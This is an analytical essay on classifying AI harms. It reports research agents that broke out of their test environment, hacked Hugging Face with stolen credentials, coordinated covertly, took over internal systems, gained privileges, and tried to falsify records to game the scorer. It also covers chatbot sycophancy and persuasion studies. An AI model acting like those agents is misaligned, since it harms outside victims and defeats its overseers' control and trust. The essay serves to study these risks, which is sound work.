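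Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for others, which wanting a high score does not explain. In the transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because the research seemed useful and they were inclined to help their "peers". Words such as "hoped" and "recognised" describe the text that the agents produced and leave open whether an agent has hopes.

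METR's counts deserve more trust than its account of the agents' motives. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. They could not run the main research model. The transcripts were so long that the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents. Such bias has less room to affect a count of the agents that posted on a message board than an explanation of why they posted.

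#### How people found and stopped it

The attack was already fading when people intervened. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face blocked the rest on 13 July and disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its own data.

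OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face break-in through an alert about a different problem. On 19 July, its monitoring software flagged agents that were taking over parts of its internal infrastructure. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym tests. It halted all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed.

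### How the definitions classify the attack

The agents clearly acted outside what OpenAI had authorised, but it is less clear whether OpenAI could readily stop them. Its staff ended the tests within about a day of understanding what was happening, and no agent seems to have resisted being stopped. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some agents noted the error and waited.

But OpenAI did not understand what was happening until a week after the attack had ended, and an off switch is of little use to people who don't know they need it. Not noticing a problem can't be enough by itself, or every unnoticed bug would count as a loss of control. The case for using the term here is stronger because OpenAI had already tried to correct the behaviour and failed. On 5 July it found that agents had taken over the shared service, so it shut the service down, replaced it and blocked the routes they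 had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and a day later agents were using the replacement to communicate. On the broad definition, OpenAI lost control of the agents for roughly twelve days, from 8 to 20 July.

The attack was not a loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it, because regaining control was not "extremely costly or impossible". OpenAI had to rebuild several systems and give up a research model, which was expensive but far from that threshold for a company of its size. Under this definition, breaking into another company would have to be grouped with the unwanted behaviour of present-day systems, such as a chatbot inventing footnotes, which Bengio and colleagues cover under reliability.

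All three conditions that Bengio and colleagues list were nevertheless present to some degree. The agents had the capability to get past controls, a propensity to use it, and an environment that gave them the chance. In at least 96 transcripts, METR found agents testing ways to falsify the record of their actions, although these were small trials aimed at the automatic scorer, not at human reviewers.

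The attack also shows that part of the Report's February assessment is out of date. The assessment said that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks" and lose track of their progress. In July, many agents ran for days. One that was running short of budget handed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and far more budget left, and that agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. Apparently, a group of agents can keep a project going that no member could sustain alone.

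In the *Playbook*, the attack would count as bounded loss of control only if it had cost at least $1.4 billion, which seems very unlikely given what the agents took. That makes it a deviation. But Stix and colleagues describe deviations as simple to stop at little or no cost, and this one occupied two companies, several outside investigators and much of OpenAI's security staff. The attack therefore fits neither category well. A separate measure of persistence would have captured how hard it was to contain.

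The definitions thus classify the same event differently, even though its facts are mostly undisputed. The stricter ones reserve the term for disasters, which keeps people from applying it to every case of chatbot misbehavior. But under those definitions, nobody could report a loss of control until it was too late to do much about it. The broad definition is more useful for recording incidents, as long as the record also states how long the loss of control lasted and how much harm it did.

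### A containment failure, a bad task or a crime

Some people would say that "loss of control" is the wrong description because it draws attention to the agents and away from OpenAI. On this view, the incident happened because the company ran dangerous tests in an environment that was not secure.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed and failed to act on. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents moving around the research network, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered a takeover, which led to a pause of about two days. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response, "with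 the benefit of hindsight".

Poor containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they tried. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. If the agents had given up on impossible tasks, or reported them as impossible, the same security gaps would have done no harm.

The tasks may have been to blame, since an agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating. METR agrees that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways around the test. ExploitGym's developers had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have expected trouble. However, the instructions clearly forbade other approaches, and agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting round it.

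The bad specification was in the training rewards, which conflicted with the written instructions. OpenAI found that the research model had earned rewards for similar conduct during training. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received full credit. In another, an agent that lacked a tool it needed gave itself extra privileges on the machine and was rewarded for it. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

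OpenAI also reports a preliminary experiment in which it gave models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. If the result holds up, it is partly reassuring about OpenAI's products. It also suggests that the company could easily have made the attack far less likely, and that the improvement depended on instructions that another user might leave out. The test measured only one kind of misbehaviour, and OpenAI ran it on its own models.

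Both explanations identify a real cause, but they point to different repairs. If the environment had been properly sealed, the agents would have tried to get out and failed, and Hugging Face would have been safe. If the tasks had been solvable, far fewer agents would have gone looking for help. With better training, neither of these other faults would have mattered much. The company could seal the environment and fix the tasks within weeks, but how to train the agents well enough is an unsolved research problem.

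#### A crime with no criminal

From Hugging Face's perspective, the attack looked like a crime. The intruder had used stolen credentials, taken private code and got into its production systems. A person who did the same would probably face prosecution in most countries.

Naming an offender is much harder. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent, and quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Having no wish to damage the house would not excuse a human burglar. If an employee had written down the same reasoning as the agents, including the admission that the work was out of bounds, we would say he meant to do it and knew it was wrong.

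An employee can also be held responsible for what he did, and nobody has a good account of how an agent could be. Blaming the agents would be convenient for the people who decided to restart the tests on 7 July. No one at OpenAI wanted the attack, so it was not misuse, but those people might have been negligent or even reckless, depending on what each of them knew. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. Another team had seen agents using one in May. The company as a whole had the knowledge it needed, but perhaps no single person did, which would make it hard to apply a test that requires one person to have a guilty mind.

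The comparison with crime is useful mainly because it draws attention to the victim. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and it made no difference to the company whether the intruder was a spy or a model attempting that test.

### Whether an unconfined system can escape

Reports of the incident often say that the agents escaped. A sceptic could object that "escaped" is the wrong word, because the environment had gaps from the start, including a connection that OpenAI had provided so that agents could download software.

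Loss of control depends on what a system has permission to do, which the objection confuses with what it is able to reach. A visitor who walks through an unlocked door marked "private" has not broken in, but has still gone somewhere without permission. The quality of the lock affects how much the building's owner is to blame. The instructions given to OpenAI's agents ruled out what they did, and the agents acknowledged this in their reasoning, so they exceeded their authority however weak the barriers were.

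Other cases are harder to classify. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. "Misconfigured" can cover very different situations. Suppose testers order a model to attack a practice network but mistakenly connect it to a real company. If the model attacks the company, it is following its orders and has no indication that the target is off limits. The error is the testers', and it doesn't fit well into the three-part division, as with the patient who got the wrong dose.

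Now suppose the model comes across customer records and staff emails, states in its reasoning that the network looks real, and carries on. The wording of its instructions still covers the attack, but no sensible person would think the testers had authorised it. This case is much closer to a loss of control. To classify such a breach, an investigator needs to know what the testers told the model and what signs it had that something was wrong, not how many organisations it breached.

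The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. These figures have the advantage of including the runs in which nothing went wrong, whereas investigators of the Hugging Face attack began with agents that had already found the message board. But an unsanctioned action is a departure from authority, and it is not a loss of control, even on the broad definition, if the testers could have stopped the model at once.

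We also can't use the two rates to judge whose models are safer. The agents had different tasks and different amounts of time, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, so this behaviour is probably not unique to one research model. A fair comparison would need the same tasks and time limits, and a written statement, made before each run, of what the agent was allowed to do. Without that statement, the testers decide what counted as unsanctioned after they have seen the result.

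## Unintended social effects: how well-meant systems change belief and behaviour

A chatbot can follow its instructions and still do harm by giving people answers they like, whereas OpenAI's agents broke theirs when they attacked Hugging Face. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his brother's wedding. If it says yes, he may never apologise. This harm would be neither misuse nor loss of control, because nobody wanted to keep the brothers apart and the company could have changed or stopped the chatbot at any time.

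Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. It is a good example of the third category because researchers have measured both how often models do it and how it affects people.

### How approval turns into flattery

Developers shape a chatbot's manners through training rather than writing them by hand. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that has had its basic training and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a request, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe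 and whether users like it.

Training a model on user feedback can teach it to flatter. Suppose a man describes a dispute with his brother. One answer tells him that he was brave to put himself first, and another says that his brother was probably hurt. If 60% of users click thumbs-up on the flattering answer and only 50% on the other, training will make flattering answers slightly more common. The clicks don't record whether the brothers are still speaking a year later. After many rounds of training, the model flatters people routinely, although nobody at the company asked for flattery.

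A company can get a similar result by rewarding engagement, meaning how long people use a product and how often they return. An answer that invites the man to go over his grievances keeps him in the conversation longer than one that prompts him to phone his brother. A social media feed that ranks posts by clicks works on the same principle.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social reward hacking" for cases where an AI exploits human social cues, for instance by flattering or mirroring people, to get better ratings. A similar fault lay behind the Hugging Face attack, where training had rewarded agents for conduct that their instructions prohibited. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but a reward based on users' clicks can favour it.

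### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

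OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release checks tested for it, so the company had only a few people's impressions to weigh against the favourable numbers, and it relied on the numbers. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, since people usually enjoy being flattered.

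OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

This account is fairly credible about how OpenAI reached its decision, since the company admits a mistake. But OpenAI called its explanation of the causes an early assessment and gave no figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become. It also did not report what happened to people who took the model's advice that weekend. The episode is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery, but we can learn very little from it about how much harm flattery does.

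The episode is also hard to classify. It was neither misuse nor a loss of control, because nobody intended the behaviour and OpenAI could reverse it within about a day. A single flattering reply that leads one man to insult his boss, like the wrong dose given to the patient, fits none of the three categories. Flattering replies become a social effect only when they change how large numbers of people treat one another.

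The safety checks that could block an OpenAI release had focused mostly on misuse, meaning "direct harms performed by a malicious user". After the episode, the company said it would also let problems with a model's personality block a launch.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put 11,587 requests to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On everyday questions about personal matters, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average.

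Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This comparison is slightly biased against the models, because choosing only posts that readers had condemned set the human approval rate at zero and meant that any disagreement with the readers counted as flattery. However, they report that the result held with other human judges.

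They gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. But that percentage counts only answers that clearly took a side. The median model did so in only 1,432 answers, which suggests that it explicitly endorsed the action in roughly a tenth of all cases, though that is still too many.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model in an eight-round live chat.

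After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a reduction of 10%. The effects were 1.5 to 3 times as large for imagined quarrels, but the live chats are the better guide to real use because people were thinking about their own relationships.

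The participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Training on ratings or return visits would therefore favour the model that made people less willing to apologise.

A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues had already reported the live chats and one of the experiments on imagined quarrels. For the published version, they added an experiment in which they told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much, so labelling AI replies would probably not solve the problem.

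The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared the sycophantic model with one that disapproved of what people had done, rather than with a neutral one. We can't tell how much of the difference arose because flattery made people surer of themselves and how much because criticism made them doubt. Cheng and colleagues reasonably left out a neutral model because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. As a result, the study measures the difference between two kinds of advice, not the effect of using a chatbot compared with using none.

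The experiments also measured intentions straight after one conversation. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who received the critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery. A letter is closer to real behaviour than a rating on a scale, but writing one for an experiment is much easier than apologising to a brother.

The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the rates of flattery may be out of date. OpenAI claimed in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less sycophantic. The findings about flattery's effects on people probably date more slowly, since those effects depend on how people respond to flattery and not on which model produces it.

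### Loneliness and heavy use

Flattery can keep people coming back to a chatbot, and one that is always available and never bored may also encourage them to rely on it for company. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested this in a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

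People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. The link was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 on a four-point scale for loneliness.

Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start. But if a woman's marriage broke up in the second week, she might have talked to ChatGPT more because of it and also felt lonelier at the end of the month. The data would look the same as if the chatbot had caused her loneliness.

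The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Participants were randomly assigned, so the results do show that design affects use. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those who typed. A developer can apparently increase use by about 40% by changing how the chatbot talks.

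For a given amount of use, people with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This result is hard to interpret because the voice itself changed how much people used the chatbot, so comparing people with equal use removes part of the voice's effect. To learn whether an engaging voice is good for people overall, we would have to compare the groups without adjusting for time. Even then, the answer would apply to people who talked for about five minutes a day because researchers had asked them to.

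Heavy users matter more than these averages suggest. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to analyse more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Most people used the chatbot in fairly neutral or practical ways, while a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. No person had to read the conversations, but the classifiers can make mistakes and covered only English.

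Companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or romantic partners, probably attract more of these heavy users. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with them as with assistants such as ChatGPT. In the trial, people who had previously used companions ended up more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Companions may have made them more prone to dependence, or people already prone to it may be more likely to use companions. Most participants had never used one, so the trial is weak evidence about the products that raise the greatest concern.

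### Small effects on very large numbers of people

A flattering chatbot can mislead far more people than a flattering friend can. An update to ChatGPT reached its users within two days, and because it has so many users, even a share too small to notice in a survey can be a large number of people.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who showed signs of distress or emotional reliance in a given week. The table multiplies those shares by the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025, and by an assumed 1.2 billion to represent ChatGPT's growth since then.

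| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | With 500 million users | With 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.8 million |

These figures illustrate scale and are not counts of people. The shares come from one company's first estimates, and both the product and its users have changed since. We also can't add up the rows, because one person can show several signs.

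False alarms are a particular problem when the condition being measured is rare. Suppose a detector wrongly flags only one in 2,000 healthy users, or 0.05%. False alarms would then account for five sevenths of an uncorrected measured rate of 0.07%. OpenAI says its system has to tolerate some false positives and warns that its estimates may change materially.

The shares also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic in a given week, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. ChatGPT may have made some of them worse and persuaded others to call a doctor. Only the row on attachment describes something that could not exist without the chatbot, and attachment is not always harmful.

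Trials can measure what a chatbot causes, unless the effect is rare. Suppose flattery ended a friendship for one user in 10,000 each year. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 120,000 friendships a year. A year-long trial of 981 people would average about 0.1 cases, so researchers would most likely see none.

Even a much larger trial of the same kind would miss some effects on society. Cheng and colleagues studied only one side of each quarrel. If both people consult a chatbot and each is told they were right, the quarrel may last longer than either conversation alone would suggest. But people might also learn to discount a chatbot's praise once they see it praising everyone. A trial that gives a flattering chatbot to scattered individuals can't detect either effect. Researchers would have to assign whole groups of friends, schools or towns to different versions of the chatbot and follow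 them for months.

These studies show that training can produce flattery and that a single exposure to it affects what people say they will do. None of them shows that chatbots have made any country lonelier, more self-righteous or worse at apologising. Any claim about whole populations is an extrapolation that depends on how often people use chatbots, how long each effect lasts and what they would have done otherwise.

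### One change of mind with three possible causes

Flattery mostly strengthens what people already think, but a chatbot can also persuade them of something new. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions.

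In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI models moved them about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. The debaters moved them 8.3 points further, the canvassers 6.9 and the ordinary online workers 4.7. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

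The models' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, their advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Conversations that contained more checkable claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

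Models also beat canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus to keep or donate. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. These donations are real behaviour, though people may be more careful with larger sums.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. One conversation therefore has little lasting influence, but some people use a chatbot every day, and nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations build up or whether people stop responding to them.

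These results come from paid volunteers who agreed to a discussion with a stranger, usually for about 15 minutes. A campaign would have to get voters to do the same without paying them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. A popular chatbot already has a large audience, while a campaign would have to find one.

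In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues' results go further, at least for text conversations. But they instructed their models to persuade, so the study does not measure how much a chatbot changes people's views when nobody has asked it to.

Suppose a retired teacher talks to a chatbot about a proposed bypass and ends up opposing it. A landowner may have paid for a chatbot that argues against the road. The teacher may already have had doubts, and a model trained to win users' approval may have reinforced them. Or the model may have acquired aims of its own in training that the bypass would obstruct. The teacher's experience and her vote could be the same in all three cases.

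| Cause of the teacher's change of mind | Category in the three-part division | Likely heading in the International AI Safety Report | Where an investigator would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landowner's instructions | Misuse | Malicious use, under influence and manipulation | Instructions, payments and messages |
| Training for approval or engagement | Unintended social effect, if it happens to many people | Systemic risks, under human autonomy | Reward signals and comparison tests |
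| The system's own aims | Loss of control, if people cannot readily stop or correct it | Malfunctions, under loss of control | Its behaviour when instructions and rewards give no reason to persuade |

The Report's headings fit the landowner's campaign and the slow growth of reliance on chatbots, but they fit the flattered teacher less well. A model influenced her without anyone meaning harm, and having one opinion reinforced is hardly a loss of autonomy. The experiments on persuasion are relevant to cases like hers as well as to malicious use, but someone who looked for evidence on changed beliefs only under malicious use could easily overlook such cases.

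The pattern of opinion changes across many users may help to identify the cause. A propagandist usually wants everyone to move in the same direction. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to a model. Flattery instead pushes each person further towards the side they were already on.

Suppose half of a town favours a bypass and half opposes it, and flattery moves everyone five points further from the middle. The average opinion stays the same, so an ordinary poll would show no change, even though the two sides are now further apart. Pollsters would have to measure the spread of opinion as well as the average to detect the shift.

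This method has limits, because a landowner could give supporters and opponents of the road different arguments, or merely try to divide the town. A system with its own aims might also push everyone the same way, so its effects would look like those of secret instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that misaligned systems will use persuasion on the people who audit them. Their experiments contain no example of this, and so far it has much less support than the other two explanations.

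A developer could also use its own model for propaganda. Hackenburg and colleagues note that companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. If a company's managers quietly trained a model to oppose new roads, investigators would trace the effect to the training, but it would still be misuse. So tracing an effect to training doesn't show that it was unintended. We also need to know why the developer chose the rewards.

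### When the company knows about the effect

"Unintended" describes somebody's state of mind, so the classification of a harm can change while the product stays the same. Suppose a company runs a randomised test on a million users and finds that a flattering version of its chatbot brings people back 3% more often but makes them less likely to repair their quarrels. The company has a less flattering version ready but keeps the flattering one because people use it more.

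The managers don't want anyone to quarrel, but they know their choice will have this result, so they have oblique intent on the ladder of legal states of mind. They also meet the rule for misuse that we used for the man with the fake nude, because they intend the act and know the facts that make it wrong. Under that rule, the effect changes from an unintended social effect to misuse by the company on the day they decide to keep the product as it is, even though every user is behaving innocently.

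As with recklessness, knowing about some harm can't be enough, because almost any design will harm a few of a billion users. In the invented case, the managers also know that their design causes the harm, and they could reduce it at a modest cost.

Real companies usually know less than that. OpenAI staff helped write up the loneliness trial published in March 2025, so the company knew that heavy use went together with emotional dependence, but not whether one caused the other. A company in that position can reasonably keep its product while it investigates, but it is reckless if it decides not to investigate because it might not like the answer.

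OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, and in October 2025 it estimated that a new version of GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable responses in conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI defined "undesirable" itself, with advice from clinicians, whose ratings agreed 71% to 77% of the time. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), a brief news item, the company continued to offer older, less secure models. If so, OpenAI reduced a known risk for most users but knowingly left those on the older models more exposed to it.

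Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the sycophantic model, but they often described it as "objective" or "fair", so many did not realise what they were choosing. This weakens the defence a company might offer, that its users want agreement and that adults are free to choose it. The choice also affects other people, such as a brother waiting for an apology, who may never have used a chatbot.

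If harms were sorted only by what a company has measured, managers could keep an effect "unintended" by never testing for it, though they could still be negligent. Before April 2025, OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not part of its release checks. OpenAI could perhaps have said then that the danger was not yet obvious. Since it published its account of the failure in May 2025, any large developer that releases a chatbot without testing it for sycophancy has been at least negligent.

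## Where the technology ends and society begins

A chatbot's flattery does harm partly because people enjoy it. We could blame the product or its users' tastes, and so far we have no rule for choosing. We need one to test whether a harm came from the technology or from society's response to it, because most unintended social effects involve both a product and many people adapting to it.

### Four ways to draw the line

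Suppose a navigation app starts sending commuters down a lane past a village school to save them three minutes. The directions are accurate, and soon 900 cars a day use the lane. One morning, a driver who is late for work hits a boy on his bicycle. We could use any of four criteria to classify this harm.

| Criterion | Question | Points to the technology if | Points to society if |
|---|---|---|---|
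| Proximate cause | What was the last step before the harm? | A system's output or action | People's reaction to the system |
| Counterfactual | Would changing one person or one system have prevented the harm? | Yes, changing this system would have been enough | No, others would have brought about the same harm |
| Location | Where does the harm appear? | In what the system does directly to someone | In institutions, markets or habits |
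| Remedy | What would stop it happening again? | A change to the system | A change to rules, incentives or habits |

The last step was the driver's carelessness, so the app was not the proximate cause. The result of the counterfactual criterion depends on the market. If nearly everyone uses the same app, changing that one system would have kept the traffic away, so the harm counts as technological. If drivers are split between five apps that give the same directions, it counts as social. The harm is also social by location, since it comes from a change in traffic and the boy may never have used the app. The remedy could be technical or social, because the app's maker could drop the lane from its routes during school hours or the council could close the lane to through traffic.

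Each criterion has a weakness. Proximate cause depends on how finely we divide up the events. The answer to the counterfactual test differs between this collision, which would not have happened if the driver had stayed at home, and collisions in the lane generally. Location is ambiguous when one product does harm in two places, as when a fake nude humiliates the woman in it and also makes the public a little more suspicious of real photographs. And a remedy can work even if it is unrelated to the cause. For example, a speed bump may protect children from drunk drivers, even though the lack of one did not cause the drinking.

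### What the last step hides

Zwetsloot and Dafoe based their structural perspective on a criticism of the first of these criteria. They argued that people who sort risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers then focus on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culpable individuals. The chain is often much longer, and governments could intervene at many earlier points.

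Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of a structural cause is the role of railways in the outbreak of the First World War. European armies planned to travel by rail, on schedules so tightly linked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation, these timetables helped to turn a crisis into a general war, even though many of the decisions were defensive and made by governments unsure of one another's plans. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains worked as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful for explaining what a structural cause is than for showing that such causes are common.

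Each perspective suggests different remedies. Someone who thinks about misuse will try to change a malicious person's motives or access. Someone who thinks about accidents will want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that the risk would fall considerably if one agent behaved differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the analogy of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. If one skier stays at home, today's avalanche may not happen, but the snow will remain and another skier could set it off.

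AI affects the circumstances in which people make decisions and is also affected by them. For example, AI can weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI lets one state track another's missiles and submarines closely enough to destroy them, the second state may feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even though the war itself might involve no AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is. They expect similar effects where AI gives attackers an advantage over defenders in cyberspace, gives large companies an advantage over small ones, or makes it cheaper to replace workers with machines.

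The structure can also affect AI by pushing people to build or deploy it unsafely. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A military planner who knows that such weapons are unreliable may still want them to keep up with an adversary. Within a country, legislatures and courts can relieve this pressure by imposing the same rules on everyone. There is no comparable authority over states, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that governments did agree on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

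The assumption that one agent makes little difference is weakest when there are few agents. If 50 companies can train a dangerous model, persuading one to stop will achieve very little. If only two can, persuading one to stop may halve the danger, or at least give the other less reason to hurry.

### A perspective, not a category

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argue that structure is first of all a perspective on risk, and that no fixed list of structural risks exists. They were responding to some readers who took "structural risk" to name a third kind of risk, alongside accidents and misuse. We can look at any accident or misuse and ask what incentives lay behind it. For example, a company might publish a language model because researchers gain prestige from publishing, and propagandists might then use the model. The propaganda would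 be misuse, but the incentive to publish would be one of its structural causes.

The question of what share of AI risk is structural has no answer, because a disaster can have both structural and technical causes. Suppose we expect ten disasters over a century. Relieving the pressure on developers would prevent eight of them, and fixing a common design flaw would prevent seven. At least five of the disasters therefore need both the pressure and the flaw. If we call 80% of the risk structural and 70% technical, we count those disasters twice, and the shares add up to 150%. More data would not bring the total to 100%.

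Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how much structural causes matter for a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. The figures of eight and seven are enough to answer the second question. Clarke and Whittlestone also allow that a writer could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, as long as the writer says so and accepts a vague boundary. Google DeepMind's category of structural risks needs a definition of this kind before anyone can use it for counting.

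Some risks are neither accidents nor misuse. The nuclear scenario is one, because it requires no malice or incompetence. In another, competent people gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind their rivals. Both would count as purely structural on almost any definition.

One co-author later doubted the whole vocabulary. In a comment, he considered calling a risk structural if it comes mostly from incentives, but he thought it unclear what "mostly" means and found the abstraction more confusing than useful. He seems right about the label. Looking for the incentives behind an accident is still useful, though, and the crash that he, Zwetsloot and Dafoe all used as an example shows why.

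### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency.

In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected the woman early enough to stop, but didn't because engineers had disabled its emergency brake to keep it from looking overcautious. That November, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which differs from their account in several ways.

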